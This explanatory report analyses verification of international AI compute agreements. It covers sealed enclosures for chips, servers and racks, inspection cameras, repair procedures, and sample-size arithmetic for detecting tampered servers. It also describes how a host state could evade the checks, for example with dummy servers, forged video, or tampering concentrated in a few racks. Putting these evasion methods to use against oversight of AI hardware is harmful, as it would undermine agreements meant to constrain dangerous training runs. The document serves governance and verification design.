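| Layer | Main weakness, according to Baker and his co-authors | What inspectors would seal |
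|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust | The chip and its key |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip | The taps and the cables around them |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Checking the results probably takes a separate, trusted group of computers | The sensors, their wiring and the trusted computers |
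| Whistleblower programmes | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are | Nothing |
| Interviews with staff | Accomplices may be able to lie undetected | Nothing |
| National intelligence | Third parties find it hard to check | Nothing |

The human layers need little new technology, so states could start with them. They can also reveal a secret data centre, which would have no seals. But an informant is unlikely to know how many operations a training run took, so a rule with a numerical limit would probably need at least one of the technical layers. Baker and his co-authors expect those layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

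As with the IAEA's pairs of seals and cameras, the layers protect each other only if no single attack can defeat several of them. Inspectors would therefore have reason to use different types of seal on the taps and the meters, even if a single type would be cheaper.

### From the chip to the building

Most early proposals placed the protective casing around the chip. Harack and colleagues also consider larger enclosures, since a monitoring device can sit between two groups of machines instead of inside each chip. This placement also works with older accelerators that lack suitable security features.

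Repairs limit the choice of what to seal, because replacing a part inside a sealed boundary means opening it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. The table applies this rate to boundaries of different sizes. It counts only accelerators, so there would be more openings wherever fans, power supplies or network cards sit inside the boundary.

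| Boundary | What has to cross it | Accelerator replacements | What it leaves to other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Power, heat and very fast data links | None inside, because staff replace the whole package | All the equipment around the chip |
| Board with one accelerator | Power, coolant or air, fast data links | One in about 220 years | Connections between boards |
| Server with 8 accelerators | Power, coolant or air, network cables | One in about 28 years | Traffic between servers |
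| Rack with 72 accelerators | Power, coolant, network cables | One in about 3 years | Traffic between racks |
| Hall with 10,000 accelerators | All of these, and people with tools and spare parts | 45 a year | What people do inside |
| Building with 100,000 accelerators | All of these, and daily deliveries | 450 a year | Work inside, and other buildings |

The package is the casing that holds the chip and its memory. Sealing it protects the signing key, and Petrie and Aarne expect that altering the circuits inside would take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Manufacturers could add the seal early in the supply chain, but inspectors could not fit it to chips already in use. The seal also does not stop someone from moving the chip. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, assembly lines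 were reportedly converting consumer graphics cards for data-centre use in November 2023. One remedy is to pair components at the factory so that they stop working if their identifiers do not match.

Data that crosses a boundary needs encryption, or the host could read or alter it on the way. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an Nvidia H100 accelerator can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours but only 128 with the wider network. They estimate very roughly that encrypting the traffic between neighbours would take 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the network traffic 0.5 per cent. This favours larger boundaries, because both kinds of traffic leave a casing around a single board, while the fast links stay inside a casing around a typical server with eight accelerators.

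A server is also a convenient unit to seal because its network card can act as the monitor. Petrie and Aarne consider the card a strong candidate because data for other servers has to pass through it and a different manufacturer can supply it. Enclosing the eight accelerators and the card in one casing makes it hard for the host to insert a cable between them.

Cooling is the main difficulty. The most powerful chips that Petrie and Aarne describe give off up to 1,200 watts each, or 9.6 kilowatts for eight. A casing that fits between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger casing can enclose the plate too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall, which makes it much more complicated than the lid of a steel canister. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air openings with metal foam, which blocks any straight path for a probe, and monitoring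 the foam's shape with radio waves. For liquid cooling, a closed loop could stay inside the casing and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Harack and colleagues see advantages in sealing a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work on one job, such as a rack of 72. A single gateway machine could then record everything that enters and leaves. They suggest keeping pods at least a few feet from other hardware to make it harder for a device placed alongside to pick up stray signals. But an attacker who opens one casing reaches 72 accelerators instead of eight, and a larger surface leaves more room for flaws.

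In a data hall, inspectors would mainly watch people. Harack and colleagues recommend controlling the entrances and installing sensors that can detect tampering but not computations, such as video and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. Even readings that seem harmless need care, because measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak data from the model it is running. Averages over longer periods are much safer.

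Harack and colleagues also sketch a movable data hall for armed forces that will not reveal where their computers are. Both sides would check the hardware at a joint facility and seal it in a shipping container, which the host could then take anywhere while the container kept sending signals. If contact was lost for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container in for inspection. A rival might still locate it by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the container's sensors registered it. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding and less precise sensors, and call the idea highly speculative.

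Data centres already have reasons to protect themselves from intruders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, protected cable routes and entry vestibules that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Inspectors, however, would be checking the operator, who employs the guards, so they would need their own cameras or seals at the same doors.

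Seals do not help at a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

For hardware already in use, a server or a rack looks like the most practical unit to seal. Inspectors could fit the seals without the chip designer's help, and repairs are infrequent enough for them to attend each opening. They would still need cameras in the hall, because the cables between sealed units would remain exposed.

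### Evidence or self-destruction

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be faster and simpler to build than a tamper-responsive one because it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. A tamper-evident enclosure suits places that inspectors can visit, and agreements under which a violation does not have to be stopped at once. If a host opened the enclosure in March and the inspector came in May, she would find the damage, but the host would have had two months of unmonitored computing.

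A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering within milliseconds. Like Oak Ridge's Whole Container Seal, it can have a conductor in its walls and electronics that measure the conductor's resistance. The electronics can also measure the conductor's capacitance, or ability to store electric charge. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages or sudden changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne would spread several sensors through the box, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker could not disable them all by attacking a single point.

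Erasing the signing key stops a host from forging records but leaves the accelerators working. Capacitors added to existing hardware could destroy the accelerators too, by releasing stored charge as a damaging surge. Tiny one-time switches called antifuses would be more thorough, but manufacturers would have to design them into the chip. A third option, a thin layer on the chip that burns intensely when ignited, is still experimental.

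The sensors need power even when the server is unplugged or in transit. The hardware-mechanisms paper assumes that accelerators stay in use for around three years, about as long as a battery lasts in the IAEA's electronic optical seal. It also suggests two sets of batteries, a larger set outside the secure area that staff could change and a smaller set inside that would trigger the response only if the change took too long.

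False alarms are much more expensive in this design. Suppose a company runs 10,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and one enclosure in 1,000 reacts by mistake each year. The company would lose 10 servers, or 80 accelerators, in addition to the 360 it would have to replace anyway at the rate of 0.45 per cent. With a tamper-evident casing, the same 10 false alarms would lead only to 10 inspections. A rival who learned how to set off the alarm could also destroy the host's data centre.

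The choice therefore depends on how much damage a host could do by cheating before the next inspection. Evidence of tampering may be enough if inspectors live on site, but if they come every three months, a host could finish a large training run between visits.

### Walls that generate a key

A third kind of enclosure uses the random variations in its walls, much as a metal cap seal uses random scratches. Suppose the walls contain a mesh with 1,000 pairs of neighbouring conductors. For each pair, the electronics record a 1 or a 0 depending on which conductor has the higher capacitance. The result is a 1,000-digit binary number that nobody chose and that differs from box to box. When the server starts, it measures the mesh, calculates a key from the number and uses it to unlock its signing key. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurement gives a different number, and the signing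 key stays locked.

The box needs no battery to protect the key while the power is off, because no usable key exists then. Measuring the mesh can take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running server. The hardware-mechanisms paper therefore proposes that, after producing the key, the same circuits switch to continuous monitoring and delete the key if a reading changes.

An attacker might try to read the number from the internal wires while the server starts. Petrie and Aarne suggest laying those wires where nobody can reach them without destroying the mesh. They see a harder problem in using such a box to disable stolen or misused chips. The key would have to unlock something the chips cannot run without, such as their basic control software. But a host would need only one unlocked copy of that software for all its machines, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer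 could supply it.

The measurement also has to give the same number every time. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), which is about fingerprints inside chips, warns that even small error rates can make the cryptography fail. Designers can correct some errors, but this weakens the protection. If heat and ageing can change up to 30 of the 1,000 digits, the electronics have to tolerate 30 wrong digits, or the server will sometimes fail to start. A thin drill that changed only 25 digits would go unnoticed. Sandia's engineers faced the same conflict with the Puck, whose filling could not be used to tell a drill hole from a worn plug.

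It is unclear whether this type of enclosure suits AI servers. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and small controllers, which use very little power, whereas an accelerator draws hundreds of watts. If the mesh's own properties form the key, uneven heating may change the reading, for example when one conductor is near a chip and its neighbour is in the path of cool air. Openings for air or coolant would also leave gaps in the mesh. Engineers would have to run such a box at full load for months, with hot and cold starts, to learn how often it locks out an honest host.

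### Cameras in the server hall

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tamper-proof cameras, and seven include on-site inspectors. Petrie and Aarne point out that data centres typically have cameras already. But those cameras belong to the operator, who could replace the footage before an inspector saw it.

The IAEA's cameras would be better, but Avellar and Grunewald found that they are not commercially available. They name the Axis Q6078-E, an ordinary security camera, as a substitute. It has a protected chip for cryptographic keys and a digital certificate that identifies it, but they could not confirm that it adds the time and place to its pictures. The certificate also does not protect the camera's housing.

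Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in another's field of view, so that the second camera records anyone who covers or opens the first. They also worry that someone could replace a live picture with convincing AI-generated video. During a remote inspection, the inspector could guard against this by asking staff to hold up a code or open a rack that she has just chosen. Unattended cameras don't allow this check, which is one reason to combine them with a laser scanner like the one in the IAEA's laser curtain, so that a forger would have to deceive both kinds of sensor at once.

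Maintenance would give the reviewers a lot to check, since staff in a hall with 10,000 accelerators would replace nearly one accelerator a week, as well as fans, cables and power supplies. A camera pointed along an aisle may show which rack a technician opened but not which cable she moved. A close-up of her hands might also show a screen or a password, so the host would probably insist on checking the pictures before they left the site.

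### How close the devices are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to five years. These chips would sit in an enclosure that destroys them when someone breaks in, which is more demanding than a casing that only shows evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the simpler casing would take one to three years. The short end of both ranges had passed by the second half of 2026, but such estimates mean little unless someone funds the work.

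Some parts exist as prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use in fine detail, and an enclosure that detects intruders by their effect on radio waves. The enclosure's developers had tested it only with metal probes, so the tests did not show whether it would detect glass or plastic ones.

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to verify chip exports. None of their ten methods relies on a sealed enclosure. One would require the owner of a sealed server to break the seal, because inspectors would name a chip at random and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to an embassy or similar office.

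*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of reliable chip identities as high and puts them one to three years away, but warns that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors. An inspector who sealed one of those dummies would have found the seal intact on every later visit. Inspectors therefore have to switch on each server before sealing it and verify each accelerator's identity using its own key.

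### Replacing one accelerator

A server with eight accelerators could have two compartments, as the IAEA's electronic optical seal does. The outer one would hold the fans and power supplies, which the host could change at any time. The inner one would hold the accelerators and a network card that records what they do, and the host and the inspector would each put a seal on its door.

On Monday one accelerator stops working. The host moves the server's jobs to another machine, lets the network card sign its latest totals, and reports the fault along with the accelerator's identifier. The inspector has a record that ends at a known time.

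On Tuesday she meets the host's representative at the server. Each checks their own seal against the reference photographs, and together they examine the casing for holes. They have to do this before the repair starts, because any damage they noticed later could have happened during the repair. With a tamper-responsive casing, both would also have to authorise the opening, for example with two codes, or the server would destroy itself. Anyone who stole both codes could then open the casing without leaving a mark.

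Next they need a spare accelerator. The two sides earlier locked six identical ones in a cabinet under both seals, and the inspector picks one at random. If the host had altered one of the six, there would be only a one in six chance of it being installed.

The host switches the server off and removes any storage drives so that the inspector cannot copy a model. The host's technician opens the inner door and replaces the accelerator. The inspector watches without touching anything, and a camera films the open compartment. When the new accelerator is in place, she compares the interior with photographs from her first inspection and looks for added cables or components.

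A host could also declare working accelerators broken, remove them and use them at a secret site. The two parties therefore put any accelerator declared broken in a sealed bag, and later destroy it together and strike it off the register. The host may prefer this anyway if it fears that the chip still holds some of its data.

They close the door, attach new seals and photograph them. If the casing derives its key from a measurement of its walls, opening the door may have changed the reading, so they must measure the walls again and register the new key. Then they switch on the server. Each accelerator signs a random number supplied by the inspector, and the network card counts the operations in a short test job whose total both sides know. If everything matches, a new record begins on Tuesday afternoon, after a gap of about a day during which the power meter should show that the server was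 off.

If each visit takes three hours, the 360 repairs a year at a company with 10,000 such servers would take 1,080 hours, less than one full-time inspector works in a year. If other parts in the inner compartment failed ten times as often as accelerators, the work would need about six inspectors. Harack and colleagues call for further study of the cost of having inspectors present for all such work. The delay could be a larger burden than the labour, especially if the server stands idle while the inspector travels.

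The host could also leave the failed accelerator in place. At a failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year, about 1.3 per cent of accelerators would fail within three years, and the data centre would lose on average about 0.7 per cent of its computing power over that time. If each failure disabled a whole server, the average loss would be about 5 per cent. Petrie and Aarne expect this approach to work better for designs in which accelerators communicate through central switches, such as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, than for Google's chips, which pass data along a grid and have trouble routing it around a failed chip. The failure rate comes from two older Nvidia models at a single data centre, and newer chips, which run hotter, may fail more often.

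## How many AI servers would inspectors have to check, and how often?

An inspector who attends repairs sees only the servers that break down, so she has to examine the seals on the others to learn whether the host has opened them. A building with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, contains 12,500 servers. At ten minutes per seal, one person would need about 260 working days to check them all, so inspectors would have to check a random sample. The IAEA already uses random selection, for instance when it remeasures a few sealed items. In its 2025 report on safeguards, it describes greater use of "improved randomization schemes" and advanced technology as key to working effectively and efficiently.

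### The size of the sample

Suppose the host has altered d of the N servers at a site, and the inspector picks n of them at random. Her chance of missing any particular altered server is 1 − n/N, and her chance of missing all of them is about (1 − n/N)^d. The parties to the agreement decide in advance how large a chance of missing everything they will accept, which statisticians call β (beta). Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the size of the sample:

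n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The exact number is slightly smaller, because a sample that misses one altered server is a little more likely to contain the next.

Suppose the host has altered 125 of the 12,500 servers in the building, and the parties accept a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. By the formula, inspectors would have to check about 296 servers, or 2.4 per cent of the total. Each altered server would have a 97.6 per cent chance of not being checked, but inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of the 125.

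The choice of β is a political decision, and a lower β requires a larger sample. A sample of 69 would give a 50 per cent chance of detection, and a sample of 452 would give a 99 per cent chance. The IAEA makes a similar choice when it sets higher detection goals for some routes to a weapon than for others. A low goal can still deter if inspectors return often, since a host with a 50 per cent chance of exposure at each of four visits a year has a 6 per cent chance of going undetected all year.

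The inspector has to check more servers to find a smaller violation. If the host has altered 125 servers, a sample of 296 contains about three of them on average, so she can miss one or two and still find another. If the host has altered only 12, she has to check about 2,762 to keep the same 5 per cent risk, more than nine times as many. For a single altered server she would need to check 11,875, which is nearly every server in the building.

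The formula also assumes that the inspector knows N. If the host's inventory leaves out 500 servers, no sample drawn from that inventory will contain them. She would have to draw her sample from a register based on manufacturers' shipments, and check that register against the racks on site.

### When a check can miss tampering

The sample sizes so far assume that the inspector recognises every altered server she examines. If she recognises tampering only with probability p, she has to divide n by p. At p = 0.5, the sample rises from 296 to 592 for 125 altered servers, and to about 5,500 for 12. For one altered server, the formula gives a sample larger than the number of servers in the building, because even checking every server would find the altered one only half the time.

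Dividing by p works only if the inspector's mistakes are independent, as when she overlooks a faint scratch on one seal but notices a similar one on the next. The Los Alamos defeat tests suggest that some mistakes are not independent, since the team knew of no way to detect about 15 per cent of its attacks. If there were a 50 per cent chance that the host had found such an attack, the inspector's 592 checks would have about a 50 per cent chance of exposing him, rather than the 95 per cent given by the formula.

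Inspectors could partly make up for this by examining a few servers much more thoroughly. If they opened 30 of the 12,500 at each visit and could recognise altered hardware, they would have about a 26 per cent chance per visit of finding at least one of the 125, however well the host had restored the seals. Over four visits the chance would be 70 per cent.

A superficial check may have a p close to zero. Someone reading the labels on the dummy servers described in a 2026 US indictment would have found nothing wrong, and one defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only to screen a random sample of chips and relying on each chip's signed proof of identity for confirmation.

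### What to do about false alarms

Suppose one check in 100 raises a false alarm, which is much better than the rate for Sandia's Puck prototypes. An inspector who made 296 checks at an honest data centre would then have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and would get about three on average.

She would also expect to find three altered servers in her sample if the host had tampered with 125. She would therefore see about three alarms at an honest site and about six at a dishonest one, and chance could easily hide the difference. If she accused the host only after seven or more alarms, she would wrongly accuse about 3 per cent of honest hosts but catch fewer than 40 per cent of dishonest ones.

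The inspector therefore needs a way to settle each alarm individually. She has to keep the host's staff away from the suspect server until she has finished, and apply a second check that does not go wrong for the same reasons as the first. If heat can discolour the seal, for example, she could open the server, compare the interior with her photographs and have each accelerator sign a random number. The agreement would have to give her the right to do this on the same visit, since a host with a week's notice could repair the damage or replace the server.

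If the second check clears 99 per cent of false alarms, the chance that any remain after a visit falls to about 3 per cent. But the check can wrongly clear altered servers. If it cleared one in five, p would fall to 0.8 and the inspector would need a sample of 370.

### The workload

If an agreement covered 200 sites of this size and inspectors visited each of them four times a year, they would make about 237,000 checks a year at 296 checks per visit. That is about 14 times the number of passive seals the IAEA verified in 2021, which was over 17,000. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, a figure that also includes other types, and carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, or about eight seals for each verification.

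Many of the seals would be in the same room, so the task is easier than it looks from the number of checks. At ten minutes each, 296 checks would take a team of three about two days. The 800 visits would require about 4,900 person-days, roughly a third of the 14,302 days that IAEA staff spent on field verification in 2023. In a safeguards brochure, the IAEA reports over 275 inspectors and more than 14,000 days in the field, or about 50 days per inspector. At that rate, the AI agreement would need just under 100 inspectors.

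The inspectors would need many more people to support them. The IAEA counted 873 safeguards staff in 2021, about three for each inspector, which suggests a total of about 300 for the AI agreement. The inspectors would also have to clear about 2,400 false alarms a year, which would add about 900 person-days at three hours each. Even if a second check cleared 99 per cent of them, the two governments would still have to discuss about two dozen each year.

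The estimate depends heavily on the size of the violation inspectors need to detect. To detect 12 altered servers at each site instead of 125, they would have to make 2.2 million checks a year. These would take about 46,000 person-days, more than three times what the IAEA spends in the field on all its work.

### Sealing racks or halls instead

Sealing larger units requires fewer seals, since the building holds 12,500 servers but only about 1,389 racks of 72 accelerators, or ten halls of 10,000. The table shows how many of these units an inspector would have to check for a 95 per cent chance of detection if the host altered 1,000 accelerators (125 servers) or only 96 (12 servers).

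| Sealed unit | Number at the site | Units opened to alter 1,000 accelerators | Sample | Units opened to alter 96 accelerators | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server (8 accelerators) | 12,500 | 125 | 296 | 12 | 2,762 |
| Rack (72 accelerators) | 1,389 | 14 | 268 | 2 | 1,078 |
| Hall (10,000 accelerators) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Sealing racks instead of individual servers hardly reduces the sample needed to detect the larger violation, because the host alters the same share of the hardware while opening far fewer units. At 200 sites, inspectors would still make about 214,000 checks a year. For the smaller violation, the number of checks would fall from 2.2 million to about 860,000. Inspectors would also have only a ninth as many seals to attach and replace.

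The table assumes that the host concentrates tampering in as few racks as possible. If the host altered one server in each of 125 racks, the inspector would need to check only about 33 racks. A host who understands this will tamper with every server in one rack before moving to the next, so inspectors should plan for that.

If the unit is a hall, the inspector can check every one at each visit. A door seal or a laser curtain would suit a hall of switched-off accelerators, but not one where staff work every day. In a working hall, an unexplained entry would raise doubts about all 1,250 servers, and the inspector would have to check about 276 of them to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the intruder had altered 12 or more.

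### How much computing matters

Before inspectors can choose a sample, someone must decide how large a violation they need to find. For nuclear material, that size is the significant quantity, the IAEA's rough measure of how much material a first bomb requires. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, 230,754 significant quantities were under safeguards in 2022 at 1,353 facilities and other locations, an average of about 170 at each.

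The inspector sets d from the significant quantity. If a store of highly enriched uranium holds 500 cans, each containing one kilogram of U-235, a thief has to empty 25 of them to collect one significant quantity, and the inspector needs to check about 56 cans to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft. She does not need to be as certain of detecting the theft of a single can, because one kilogram is far from enough for a bomb.

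For AI, the counterpart would be the number of servers a host needs for a forbidden training run. With the 10²⁶ FLOP limit from the lockout example and the same 400 trillion operations per second for each accelerator, one server with eight accelerators would need 990 years to finish such a run. A host could finish sooner with more servers, but it could not take unlimited time, because accelerators stay in service for only about three years before they wear out or become outdated.

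| Length of the run | Servers needed | Sample for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 12,500 (the whole site) | 1 |
| 3 months | 3,960 | 9 |
| 1 year | 990 | 38 |
| 3 years | 330 | 113 |

The invented case of 125 altered servers was stricter than this rule requires. Those servers would need about eight years to complete the forbidden run, and 12 altered servers would need more than 80. The smallest violation inspectors have to worry about is about 330 altered servers, or roughly 2,640 accelerators.

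A slow run also gives inspectors more opportunities to detect it. If they check only 38 random servers a year at each site and spread the checks evenly, they have about a 95 per cent chance of catching any of the longer runs before it ends, whether the host uses 990 servers for one year or 330 for three. Dividing the run among several sites does not help the host avoid detection, provided inspectors check all the sites at the same rate. For 200 sites, that is 7,600 checks a year, less than half the number of passive seals the IAEA verified in 2021.

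The chance of discovery reaches 95 per cent only at the end of the run, so inspectors might not discover the tampering until the last week. The favourable result also depends on the host having to open every server that takes part. If the host could hide a whole hall's work by altering one monitoring device, d would be 1 and inspectors would have to check every such device at every visit.

The limit may also be in the wrong place. The physics of uranium does not change, but the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari also describes ways to make models more capable without crossing a threshold, such as training an existing model further or training a new model on a larger one's outputs. If the runs that matter needed only 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the assumed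 limit, inspectors would need 100 times as many checks, or about 760,000 a year. An AI agreement would have to revise its significant quantity regularly, and each reduction would increase the inspectors' work in proportion.

### How often inspectors would have to come

The IAEA (2025) calls the one-month deadline for detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium a timeliness goal. The shorter the goal, the more often inspectors have to visit.

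For an AI data centre, the goal would depend on how long the fastest forbidden run takes, which is 29 days in the example building. Inspectors who visited every three months would find evidence of the run in the first server they checked, but the model would already exist.

Monthly visits to 200 sites would mean 2,400 a year, compared with the 3,136 field verifications the IAEA carried out in 2023. If each visit took as many person-days as an average IAEA verification, about 4.6, the total would be about 11,000 person-days, or more than 200 inspectors. A similar number of people would be enough to station one inspector permanently at each site, although cover for holidays and illness would raise the total. Detecting a large forbidden run therefore requires few checks but frequent visits, and the visits take most of the inspectors' time.

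Even monthly visits would be too infrequent at a larger site. A host with a million accelerators could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Monitoring would require equipment that reports when inspectors are away, or a resident inspector who checks a few servers every day.

If inspectors only need to discover tampering eventually, they can make fewer checks at each visit. Seventy-four checks at each of four visits give about a 52 per cent chance of finding at least one of 125 altered servers each time, and a 95 per cent chance over the year. This takes a quarter of the 237,000 checks calculated above. The saving holds only if the host alters the servers before the first visit and the seals still show the damage months later.

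### What inspectors could do now

Ansari rates 20 methods of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale and places on-site inspection in the top category, "currently deployable". Ansari cites earlier work by Barnett and co-authors, who found no technological obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres, but cautions that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

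Avellar and Grunewald reach much the same view of inspections under American export controls. They rate on-site visits as highly effective but intrusive and costly, and recommend keeping them for high-risk cases. Inspectors could use cheaper methods to decide where to go. A network of trusted servers could time a chip's reply to a message, which limits how far away the chip can be, and a suspicious result could lead to a video inspection or a visit. They report estimates of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for such a network. It would only locate chips, so a host running a forbidden program at the declared address would pass.

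Brundage and co-authors, whose work Ansari summarises, are less optimistic about the most demanding audits. They consider the highest of their four levels of assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". At that level, inspectors would arrive at short notice, verify the hardware's signed statements, take samples apart destructively and monitor the site continuously for deliberate deception.

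The two ratings are compatible because Ansari's top category covers only the visit. Inspectors could walk into a data centre next month, count the racks and read serial numbers. The calculations in this section also require seals that work on hot servers, and measured values for p and the false alarm rate. Nobody has published either value for AI hardware, so the sample size is known only for a perfect seal, where it is 296.

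The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft published in March 2026 for AI companies that want protection against the most capable states, includes a rule on inspecting components for tampering, copied from NIST, the American standards agency. The rule lets an organisation choose whether to inspect at random, at fixed intervals, when something looks suspicious, or in some combination of these ways. The draft's own guidance calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-ray imaging, material analysis and electrical tests, but gives no sample size or interval. It also calls for companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery.

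A company that follows the draft is looking for tampering by outsiders, who may not know when the next inspection is due. Under an agreement between states, the host is the suspect and could prepare for inspections on a fixed schedule. States that borrowed the rule would have to require the random option and decide who generates the random numbers. A host might fear that an inspector who chose freely would keep returning to the servers that hold its most valuable models. The two sides could avoid this by generating the numbers together on the morning of the visit, with a coin-flip protocol like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose for their gateway.
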